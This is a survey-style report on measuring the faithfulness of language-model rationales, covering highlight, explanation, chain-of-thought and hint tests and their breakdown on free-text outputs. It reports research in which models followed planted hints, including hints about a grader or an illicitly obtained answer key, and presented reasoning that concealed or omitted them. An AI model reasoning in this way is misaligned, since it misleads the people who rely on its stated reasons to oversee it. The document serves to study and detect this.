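# Measuring the faithfulness of rationales when the output is free text instead of a fixed choice

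## Rationales and what it means for one to be faithful

A rationale is an account of why a language model produced a particular output. Suppose a parent asks a model how a family of four should get from Edinburgh to London, and mentions loving trains. The model writes a page of advice that compares the train, the plane and the car, recommends the train, suggests when to book, and ends with the reason that small children can move about on board. The reason is sensible, but the parent may still want to know whether it influenced the recommendation. Perhaps the model would have recommended the train just as readily to a couple without children. Or perhaps it recommended the train because of the parent's remark about loving trains, and would otherwise have recommended flying.

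A rationale is faithful to the degree that it describes what caused the model's output. People read rationales to decide whether to rely on a model and to find out where it goes wrong, and a rationale that gives the wrong causes misleads them about both.

### The forms a rationale can take

A highlight marks the words or passages of the input that supposedly mattered most. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) uses a fact-checking example about whether the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. A highlight for the model's verdict might pick out the words "Rodney", "California" and "USA", or it might link a phrase in the claim ("the most populous county in the USA") to a phrase in the evidence ("Los Angeles County"). Usually a separate procedure computes the highlight, for instance by deleting each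 word in turn and recording how much the model's output changes.

A written explanation is a rationale in the model's own sentences, like the remark about small children. Its position matters. Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the output and $z$ for the explanation, and read $\sim$ as "drawn from" and the bar as "given". If the explanation comes after the output, the model generates

$$y \sim p(y \mid x), \qquad z \sim p(z \mid x, y),$$

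and if it comes before,

$$z \sim p(z \mid x), \qquad y \sim p(y \mid x, z).$$

An explanation written after the output cannot have caused it and can at best describe the cause correctly. When the explanation comes first, the model produces its output from text that includes the explanation, so the explanation can be a cause of the output, though this is not guaranteed.

Chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its final output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm: the model works out that the third side is 13 cm, adds the three sides and answers that the perimeter is 30 cm. Researchers introduced the technique mainly to make answers more accurate, but many now also read the steps as an explanation. In a sample of 1,000 papers on chain of thought from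 2024 and 2025, Barez and colleagues estimate that 21.7% rest a method or a safety argument on the steps reflecting the model's internal computation. (A language model did the classifying, from excerpts, so the figure is rough.)

Citations are the least obvious kind of rationale. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, treat the citations that a model writes along with its answer as a kind of self-explanation. For example, a model that is given a few retrieved documents and asked for the capital of Germany might answer "Berlin" and cite a document that names Berlin as the capital. The citation implies that the answer came from that document, but the model may have learned the answer in training and cited a document that happened to agree. Wallat and colleagues therefore call a citation faithful only if the document was among those retrieved,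 supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. In the Berlin example, the text is the same whether or not the document had that effect, so reading it can't show whether the citation is faithful.

### Two ways to fail

For Barez and colleagues, a faithful explanation identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. A rationale can therefore go wrong by stating a factor that had no influence or by omitting one that did. The rationale in the travel advice contains a false statement if the children made no difference to the recommendation, and it is incomplete if the remark about trains was decisive but is left out. It can be incomplete even if the children mattered a good deal.

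Barez and colleagues give two examples of unfaithful rationales from Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the internal workings of Anthropic models. In the first, the prompt posed a trigonometry problem and hinted that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation ending in 4, but the tracing showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4. The derivation presented the result as ordinary arithmetic. In the second, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly using features that behave like a lookup table, roughly "something near 36 plus something near 60". When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying. Barez and colleagues class this account as incomplete, since it omits the lookup. It arguably also contains a false statement, because it describes a schoolbook procedure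 in place of the lookup.

Factors that a rationale omits are harder to catch than factors it wrongly states, because a reader who doubts a stated factor knows what to change to test it, but someone has to think of an omitted factor before it can be tested.

For Barez and colleagues, a complete chain of thought captures the causally important parts of the model's reasoning without having to put every internal computation into words. They also ask that the reasoning be sound, meaning logically correct, but concede that this is not a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason badly. It is better to leave soundness out when measuring faithfulness, because a faithful account of a bad inference will contain that inference.

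Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. They point out that any explanation simplifies and so loses information, which means that one can always find an input on which a given method fails. Under a strict test of "faithful" or "unfaithful", every method would therefore fail. On a graded scale, a method may be faithful enough for one task, or for one region of inputs, and useless for another.

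### Plausibility, and the other meaning of "faithful"

Plausibility is how convincing a rationale seems to people. Jacovi and Goldberg insist on separating it from faithfulness because they worry that a plausible explanation can mislead. For example, when a judge consults a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, a persuasive explanation that is wrong about the model's reasoning leaves the judge worse off than one that looks like nonsense.

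A rationale can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would be a false report of what the model relied on.

A second meaning of "faithful" often causes confusion. In research on summarisation, a summary is faithful if the source document supports its content. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had annotators compare one-sentence summaries with 500 BBC articles. The annotators found unsupported content in more than 70% of the summaries. One article described Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary wrongly described a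 rival, Sadiq Khan, as a former mayor. Another gave the year of the election as 2016, which was true but unfaithful in this sense because the article did not mention the year.

This usage is still current. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, define faithfulness as agreement with the source or with the known facts, and *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) applies the phrase "faithfulness gap" to answers whose citations do not support their claims. Wallat and colleagues call that second property citation correctness, which is clearer. Text can easily be faithful in one sense and not the other. For example, a summary of the Goldsmith article could match it in every detail while the model's explanation of why the summary led with the vote share was false. Here "faithful" always refers to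 the causes of an output, and "agreement with the source" refers to the other meaning.

They also differ in how anyone could check them. Malin and colleagues treat human judgement as the gold standard, the trusted reference for scoring cheaper measures. That is reasonable for summaries, since a person can compare the summary with the article, but a person has nothing comparable to check a rationale against.

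### Why no gold standard exists

Nobody has a list of the true causes of a model's output to check a rationale against. Sun gives two reasons. The model's reasoning path is hidden, and it is unclear whether there is any single path that could be written out in words and used as the reference. The path is hidden even though anyone who runs an open model can record every number it computes. There are billions of these numbers, and none comes with a label such as "the user loves trains", so people have to infer which ones mattered and what they mean in human terms.

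Asking people to grade rationales does not solve this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need them. They also rule out scoring rationales against reasons people wrote in advance, because those reasons record what the model should have considered, and a wrong answer reached for strange reasons also needs explaining.

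Asking the model again only produces another rationale. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that real introspection is unlikely because a model generates its explanation through the same process as its prediction and has no access to information about that process. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' self-explanations, though imperfect, help predict their behavior, and that privileged self-knowledge gives models some advantage. That advantage is a reason to test self-explanations, but not to treat them as a standard for faithfulness.

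Every test of faithfulness therefore infers the causes, either by intervention or by examining the model's internals, as in the addition example. An intervention changes the input or the written reasoning to see whether the output responds as the rationale implies. For the travel advice, that could mean deleting the remark about trains and asking again. Both methods have limits. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests which only compare outputs measure whether a model is consistent with itself. Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, since a model could produce its answer and its explanation by separate internal processes that happen to agree. Internal evidence comes closer to showing the causes, but a match with a few selected signals may cover only part of the computation.

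### How a language model generates text

Interventions on free text run into a further difficulty, which comes from the way models write. A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$P(w_i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

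Here $u_i$ is the score of token $w_i$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting normally around 1. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". Each of these token probabilities depends on all the text so far. The model then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next position.

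In most uses, the model samples the next token, meaning it draws one at random according to the probabilities. Over a hundred runs of the toy example, about 44 would continue with "all" and about 33 with "the". Runs that draw different tokens then have different prefixes, so their later probabilities also differ and the texts diverge. A lower temperature makes the most probable token more likely to be drawn. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token.

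The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. If each of 300 tokens had a probability of 0.8, the full text would have a probability of about $10^{-29}$. Even a model that gives each token a high probability is very unlikely to generate the same text of that length twice.

Output often varies even at temperature zero, which should remove the variation. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines sent a large Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". They differed because a server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the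 batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds and rounds numbers. Software that fixed the order made all 1,000 texts identical. Few users of a commercial model can fix this order, and some cannot even choose the temperature. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, no longer accepts sampling settings, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

So if someone deletes the remark about trains and gets a different page of advice, they have learned little yet, because a second run on the unchanged request would probably have given a different page too.

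### Fixed-answer and open-ended tasks

In a fixed-answer task, the output is one of a short known list, such as a label, yes or no, or an option from A to D. Jurafsky and Martin show how a model can judge the sentiment of "I like Jackie Chan". They give it a sentence that stops just before the verdict and compare the probability of "positive" as the next token with that of "negative". To see whether a change to the input affected the output, one only has to check whether these two probabilities changed.

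In an open-ended task, such as writing a summary, advice or code, the output is free text, and answers that differ in wording and content can all be acceptable. Maynez and colleagues use "open-ended" more narrowly, for tasks like story writing, and exclude summarisation because the source constrains it. This report includes summarisation because one article still allows many good summaries, and that variety makes measurement hard. Most work on faithfulness has studied tasks with fixed answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, for example, describes extending its measure from classification to free text as an open problem.

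If the parent asks "Train or plane, one word only", the task has a fixed answer and a rationale has one choice to explain. A page of free-text advice contains several choices: recommending the train, dismissing the car, urging an early booking, and leaving out the cost of the taxi at the other end. The reason about small children may faithfully explain the first choice but have nothing to do with the others.

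## How faithfulness is scored when the answer comes from a fixed list

When the answer is one word, a tester can delete the parent's remark about loving trains and immediately see whether the answer changes from "train" to "plane", or whether "train" becomes less probable. The standard tests of faithfulness all follow this pattern. They differ mainly in whether the tester changes the words of the input, the model's written reasoning, or a hint added to the prompt.

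### Removing the highlighted words

For highlights, the usual scores come from a benchmark called ERASER. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, brought together seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. They also proposed two scores for whether a highlight shows what the model itself relied on. Write $m(x)_j$ for the probability that model $m$ gives to label $j$ on input $x$, where $j$ is the label it originally predicted, and $r$ for the highlighted words. Then

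$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j,$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the input without the highlight.

Suppose a model labels a film review "positive" with probability 0.92, and the highlight marks a few admiring phrases. When the tester deletes those phrases and runs the model again, the probability of "positive" falls to 0.35. When the model sees only the phrases, the probability is 0.88. Comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.35 = 0.57, so deleting the phrases removed most of the model's support for the label. Sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04, so the phrases were nearly enough by themselves. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because the score measures a loss, so a lower score is better.

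A highlight that covers the whole review would get a perfect sufficiency score of zero, and deleting it would leave the model with no text. Scores are therefore comparable only between highlights of similar length. Many methods give every word an importance score instead of marking a passage. For these methods, DeYoung and colleagues either cut the ranking at the average length of the human highlights or average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. Redundancy is a separate problem. If the review praises the film in two places and the highlight marks only one, deleting it may barely change the probability, even though the model used both.

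The scores also depend on the model, so DeYoung and colleagues report scores for random highlights as a baseline. On film reviews, random rankings scored 0.058 for comprehensiveness and 0.330 for sufficiency, while LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the outputs on many altered inputs, scored 0.187 and 0.093. On a fact-checking dataset, rankings taken from the model's attention weights (internal numbers that govern how much it draws on each token) scored 0.037 for comprehensiveness, which is hardly evidence of faithfulness, since random rankings scored 0.034. LIME did well on most of the datasets, though the test somewhat favors it because both identify important words by altering the input.

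The film reviews also show that a more plausible rationale can be less faithful. Attention weights agreed with the human highlights better than LIME did, but their comprehensiveness was lower, at 0.129 against LIME's 0.187.

### Inserting a word and reading the explanation

A written explanation can't be tested by deletion so easily, because many of its words do not occur in the input. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, add something to the input instead. Their counterfactual test has four steps:

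1. Run the model on the original input and record its label.
2. Insert a word or short phrase $W$ into the input and run the model again.
3. Keep the insertion only if the label changes.
4. Check whether the new explanation mentions $W$. If it does not, count the explanation as unfaithful.

One of their examples pairs a description of a man in a black suit, playing in an orchestra, with the sentence "A tall person in a suit." The model has to decide whether the description implies the sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open, and it answers "neutral" (open). Inserting "blue" before "suit" changes the answer to "contradiction", but the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", doesn't mention "blue".

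The final score is the share of all test inputs for which the tester finds such a case. For the worst-scoring model on a set of commonsense questions, at least one insertion changed the answer to 67.45% of the questions, and the explanation left out the inserted word in 87.54% of those cases, which gives a score of 59.04%. The researchers tested small models they had trained for the task, so the figure is now of historical interest. Atanasova and colleagues stress that it does not estimate how often explanations are unfaithful. The search tried four words at each of four positions, and a longer search would probably have found more failures.

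They also acknowledge a possible confounder. An inserted word can shift the model's attention to another part of the input, which the explanation may then report correctly. In the example, "blue" might have made the model weigh "tall" differently. They expect such cases to be rare but did not check.

Their second test works in reverse, building a new input from the explanation. Given "Many people standing outside of a place talking to each other" and a sentence about people having a chat before work, a model answered "neutral" and explained that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. The researchers then gave it only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", and it answered that the first implies the second, so the stated reason was not enough to produce the original answer. This test is close to sufficiency for written explanations, but it works only where explanations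 follow a predictable form. On one dataset, the researchers could rebuild fewer than half of the inputs.

The counterfactual test is still in use. For example, *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses a GPT model to write 20 insertions for each input, because inserting random words produces incoherent sentences.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, found two faults in the test that inserts a word into the input and checks whether the explanation mentions it. A model that copies its whole input into every explanation gets a perfect score, since it never omits the inserted word. The test also counts a shift in a label's probability from 49% to 51% as a change, because the top label flips, but ignores a shift from 1% to 49%.

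Their replacement, the correlational counterfactual test, keeps every insertion and measures how far it moved the whole set of label probabilities. If $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities before and after, the total variation distance is

$$\text{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y} |P(y) - Q(y)|,$$

summed over the labels $y$. With two labels, the shift from 49% to 51% has a distance of 0.02 and the shift from 1% to 49% has a distance of 0.48. The tester then records a 1 or a 0 for whether each explanation mentions the inserted word, and correlates these with the distances over all insertions:

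$$\text{score} = \text{corr}(\text{TVD}_i, M_i),$$

where $M_i$ is the 1 or 0 for insertion $i$. A positive score means that the explanations mention influential words more often than words that did little. Copying the input no longer helps, because a model that mentions every word gives no sign of which ones mattered.

The two tests can disagree sharply. When Llama 2 70B gave its answer first and then explained it, its explanations scored as most faithful on a set of commonsense questions under the original test, with 24.1% unfaithful, compared with 29.3% on sentence pairs like the one about the suit. The newer test's correlations reversed that order, at 0.083 for the commonsense questions and 0.411 for the sentence pairs. The explanations of the commonsense answers were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned influential and irrelevant words alike. But the newer test still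 only matches words, so an illogical explanation would score well if it contained the right ones.

### Interfering with the written reasoning

In both of those tests, the tester only reads the explanation. Because a chain of thought comes before the answer, a tester can also edit it and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They sampled 100 chains of thought for each question, split them into sentences, and measured the probability of each answer option after a fixed closing prompt.

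Their first test, early answering, looks for reasoning written after the model has in effect settled on its answer. The tester cuts the chain $s_1, \dots, s_n$ after each sentence in turn and makes the model answer from what is left. The result is the rate at which the shortened chain leads to the same answer $a$ as the full one:

$$S_i = \Pr\left[a(s_1,\dots,s_i) = a(s_1,\dots,s_n)\right].$$

The tester plots this rate against the share of the chain kept. The area above the curve summarises how much the answer depended on the later sentences, and it is zero if the answer never changes. The area was 0.44 on algebra word problems and 0.02 on easy school science questions, where the model was right 96% of the time with or without reasoning.

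In the second test, a language model rewrites one sentence of the original model's reasoning to include a mistake, and the original model continues from there. One problem states that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The correct share is 7.2%. After the rewrite changed 24% to 20%, the original model calculated 6%, which was not on the list, and picked 4.67%. A changed answer shows that the model was using its written steps. Ranking the tasks by their areas for this test gave nearly the same order as before.

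The other two tests measure accuracy instead of changed answers, so they need an answer key as well as a list of options. One replaces the chain with a row of dots to check whether the model benefits merely from having more tokens to compute with. Lanham and colleagues found no gain from the dots. The other checks whether the chain's exact wording carries information that human readers would miss, by having a model that has not seen the question paraphrase the beginning of the chain. Accuracy stayed about the same, which is evidence against such hidden information in the tested model's chains.

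Reasoning can affect an answer without improving it. On a set of logic questions, the chain of thought raised accuracy by only about one point, but the area for early answering was 0.26, the second highest of the eight.

### What an unchanged answer can mean

As a shortcut for comparing models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues measured how often each model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought. On seven of the eight tasks, the model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. They concluded that larger models reason less faithfully on most of these tasks.

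Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of open models and found a confounder in the answer list. Weak models often favor a particular letter whatever the question. A model that always picks A gives the same answer with and without reasoning, and so looks completely unfaithful. To correct for this, they shuffled the options and measured how often the model picked the same letter again. For a set of questions $D$, with $\tilde{x}$ as the shuffled version of question $x$ and a bracket worth 1 if its contents are true and 0 if not, the scores are

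$$U = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \left[\text{NoCoT}(x) = \text{CoT}(x)\right], \quad N = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \left[\text{NoCoT}(x) = \text{NoCoT}(\tilde{x})\right], \quad U_{\text{norm}} = \frac{U}{N}.$$

After the correction, the apparent unfaithfulness of the smallest models largely disappeared. But the corrected score followed accuracy closely. $R^2$, the share of variation that a straight line accounts for, rose from 0.025 to 0.74. Bentham and colleagues doubt that a score so strongly correlated with accuracy measures faithfulness, and advise against using it.

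Part of that link comes from the formula itself, as three imaginary models facing four options show:

| Model | $U$ | $N$ | $U/N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Always right, with or without reasoning | 1.00 | 0.25 | 4 |

An accurate model picks the right option even when its letter changes, so it chooses the same letter as before only a quarter of the time. This low $N$ raises the ratio. The correction removes the effect of letter preference, but it also makes accurate models look unfaithful.

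The uncorrected score has a related weakness. A capable model may reach the same answer with or without writing out the steps because the question is easy for it, and the steps may still describe its method correctly. Lanham and colleagues say that reasoning written after the fact can be faithful. Their tests are better read as measures of how much an answer depends on the written reasoning. Dependence and faithfulness seem to be related, though. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites later work in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well.

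### Planting a hint

A hint test plants a possible cause of the model's answer and checks whether the rationale omits it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with the founding demonstration, in 2023. They added text that favored a particular answer, and the models' answers shifted towards it, but the chains of thought did not mention the added text. In early 2025, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) applied the method to reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought.

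The tester first asks a question without a hint, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different answer, for example a line stating that a Stanford professor favors option C. Only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer count. For each of these, a second language model usually judges whether the chain of thought credits the hint. In the notation of *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), slightly simplified, the acknowledgement rate is

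$$\frac{\sum_i \left[a_{u,i} \neq h_i \ \text{and}\ a_{h,i} = h_i \ \text{and the reasoning credits } h_i\right]}{\sum_i \left[a_{u,i} \neq h_i \ \text{and}\ a_{h,i} = h_i\right]},$$

where $h_i$ is the hinted answer to question $i$, and $a_{u,i}$ and $a_{h,i}$ are the model's answers without and with the hint.

A model can switch to the hinted answer for reasons unrelated to the hint. If it picks at random from the three other options, it will match the hint a third of the time. The test then counts the model as unfaithful for not mentioning a hint that had no effect. To make such matches rarer, *CRoS* (2026) removes the options and has the model supply the answer itself. It also uses only wrong hints, on questions that the model gets right without help. Each question still has a single hinted answer to check for.

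Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. When the hint was presented as information obtained through unauthorized access to a system, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Anthropic cautions that the questions were all multiple-choice and not hard enough to require a chain of thought.

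Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models that anyone can download and run. He used 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the overall rate was 69.7%. The number of active parameters predicted almost nothing. The kind of hint mattered a good deal:

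| Hint | What the prompt claimed about the hinted answer | Switches to it | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | An expert professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags in the prompt list it as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unethical | It comes from unauthorized access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

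(The sixth hint moved the target answer to position A. It caused few switches, and Young left it out of these rates.)

Young had expected the models to conceal the metadata and grader hints most, but they least often acknowledged hints that appealed to their own earlier answer or to an expert. He suggests that training may encourage models to flag rule-breaking, but that admitting deference conflicts with training to reason independently. The study does not test this explanation.

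Young's acknowledgement rate for DeepSeek R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. He lists three likely reasons: his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and his judge accepted a broader range of statements as acknowledgement. Changing the judge affects the rate even on identical outputs, with the overall rate rising from 69.7% to 82.6% under a second classifier. An acknowledgement rate therefore means little without the exact hint and the judge's instructions.

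The rate also depends on which text counts as the rationale. In a rough keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. He describes this as suppression, though a short final answer may leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

### Does an unmentioned hint make the reasoning unfaithful?

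Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (ACL 2026) that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any readable account leaves out most of a model's computation, so a chain of thought that omits the hint may still describe other parts of the process correctly.

Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual result. Three small models left out the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed their answer, though the judge found only 31% of the mentions that human annotators found. They then applied other tests to the chains that had failed. Replacing such a chain with three dots often changed the answer, in up to 60% of cases for one combination of model and hint. So some chains that never mentioned the hint still affected the answer.

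Next they drew 128 samples for each question and calculated how likely a reader would be to see at least one mention of the hint among $k$ of them. If $n$ samples switched to the hinted answer and $c$ of those mentioned the hint,

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

averaged over questions. With the professor hint and $k = 16$, Gemma-3-4b reached nearly 0.9, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With hints in metadata, or with black squares marking an option, the curves for all three hardly rose. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the professor hint often affects the reasoning without appearing in any one account of it, whereas with the other hints the models may be unable to give a faithful account at all.

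This result is weaker than it looks, because faithful@$k$ rises with $k$ whenever some samples mention the hint and others do not. If 10 out of 100 switched samples mention it, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is about 0.84. But users normally read only one chain of thought, and nine times out of ten it would not mention the hint. The flat curves are also expected, because when almost no samples mention the hint, faithful@16 stays close to zero. According to the paper's abstract, much of the apparent unfaithfulness comes from tight token limits, but the experiment increased the number of samples, not their length. In Anthropic's results, the chains that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

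Their evidence on causation is stronger. A hint can act on the answer directly or by way of the reasoning. To separate the two, they took the chain $c_h$ that the model had written under the hint, without mentioning it, and placed it after the original question $x$, which contained no hint. They compared the probability $p_h$ of the hinted answer with its probability after the model's ordinary chain $c$:

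$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right].$$

With the professor hint, this effect differed reliably from zero for all three small models on all three datasets, so the written reasoning carried part of the hint's influence on the answer. The reasoning could still mislead. If a model writes an argument for option C because the professor favored C, that argument will push the answer towards C, and a reader will think the model started from the argument rather than the hint.

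Zaman and Srivastava argue that leaving out the hint does not prove a chain of thought unfaithful, though they do not claim that all chains are faithful. They are right if "unfaithful" means that nothing in the chain reflects the real process. But omitting a decisive cause is one of the two ways a rationale can fail, and the hint test detects it. They accept the test as a measure of whether a model reports a known influence on its answer. This is useful to someone who reads chains of thought to find out what influenced a model, although the test covers only the influences that a tester thought to plant. A low rate of mentioning the hint also does not show that the rest of the reasoning is false.

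### What the tests have in common

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) complains that hints, cuts and edits are each tied to a particular task or shortcut, so that testers must design them afresh for every setting. They also share four requirements, all of which a fixed answer list meets:

- The tester knows the possible outcomes in advance. Comprehensiveness needs the probability of one label, total variation distance needs the probabilities of all of them, and a hint has to name a specific answer.
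- Each output contains a single decision, so there is no doubt about what the rationale is supposed to explain.
- The tester can tell whether the output changed by comparing two labels or two probabilities. Differences in wording do not count.
- There is a chance level. Random highlights give a baseline for comprehensiveness, the correlational test has an expected score of zero when mentions are unrelated to influence, and an answer that moves at random among four options will match a hint a third of the time.

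## What goes wrong when the same tests meet free text

When the parent gets a page of advice instead of one word, the tester no longer has a list of possible outcomes, a single decision to explain, an easy way to compare answers, or a chance level. The fixed-answer tests will often still produce a number, so the tester can easily overlook that it has lost its meaning.

### Wording changes by itself

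Many fixed-answer scores begin by checking whether the output changed. Sun, for example, uses all-or-nothing versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. With $f(x)$ as the model's prediction on input $x$, $r$ as the highlighted words and a bracket worth 1 if its contents are true, they are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \left[f(x \setminus r) \neq f(x)\right], \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \left[f(r) = f(x)\right].$$

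Higher is better for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If $f(x)$ is a page of text, practically any deletion from the input produces a different page, and practically no highlight reproduces the original page on its own. Random and excellent highlights therefore both get the best possible comprehensiveness and the worst possible sufficiency.

Setting the temperature to zero does not solve this. In the 1,000 runs by Thinking Machines at temperature zero, the most common text about Richard Feynman appeared only 78 times. The chance that two runs give identical texts is $\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the share of runs that gave text $i$, and this sum can't exceed the largest share, 0.078. At least 92% of pairs would therefore count as "changed" even though the request was the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number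 and version of the processors also affect the text, and that small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought.

The test that inserts a word and then checks whether the explanation mentions it has the same problem. With free text, almost every insertion changes the output and so passes the test's filter. If the tester adds "blue" before "suitcase" in the travel request, the wording of the page changes, the explanation does not mention "blue", and the test records the explanation as unfaithful.

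A tester comparing free-text outputs needs a rule for which differences matter. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) lists 17 obstacles to explaining generated text by scoring the words of the input, including the lack of an obvious threshold for when a prediction has changed significantly. Sampling several outputs and comparing their meaning helps, but the tester still has to decide which differences in meaning count.

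### The probability of the original text

A tester can avoid sampling altogether by keeping the original text and calculating how much less probable it becomes when part of the input is missing. *ContextCite* (2024), which traces a response back to passages in the prompt, uses this as one of its measures of quality. For a response $R$ to a question $Q$ with context $C$, the score for removing passages $r$ is

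$$\text{drop} = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus r, Q).$$

Because the probability of a text is a product over its tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid C, Q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

To calculate each term, the tester gives the model the original tokens up to that point and records the probability it assigns to the next original token, even if the model would have written a different one. This is called teacher forcing. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses it to keep random variation in sampled outputs from obscuring the effect of an intervention.

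Long texts have larger drops than short ones, other things being equal, so a tester may divide by the number of tokens. Suppose a model reads several documents and writes a 40-token sentence about a company's new office in Edinburgh. Only one passage names the city. With that passage in the prompt, the first token of the city's name has a probability of 0.9. Without it, the probability is 0.01, and the model would almost certainly name another city. The other 39 probabilities stay the same. The mean drop is

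$$\frac{\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.01}{40} = \frac{-0.105 + 4.605}{40} \approx 0.11.$$

The mean would fall by the same amount if every token became about 11% less probable (for example, going from 0.80 to 0.71), and that might not reverse any decision. In a 300-token text, the change of city would lower the mean by only 0.015.

Using the total drop instead of the mean avoids the dilution, but the result is still ambiguous. A total drop of 45 could come from ten reversals like this one, or from a 300-token text in which each token became 14% less probable.

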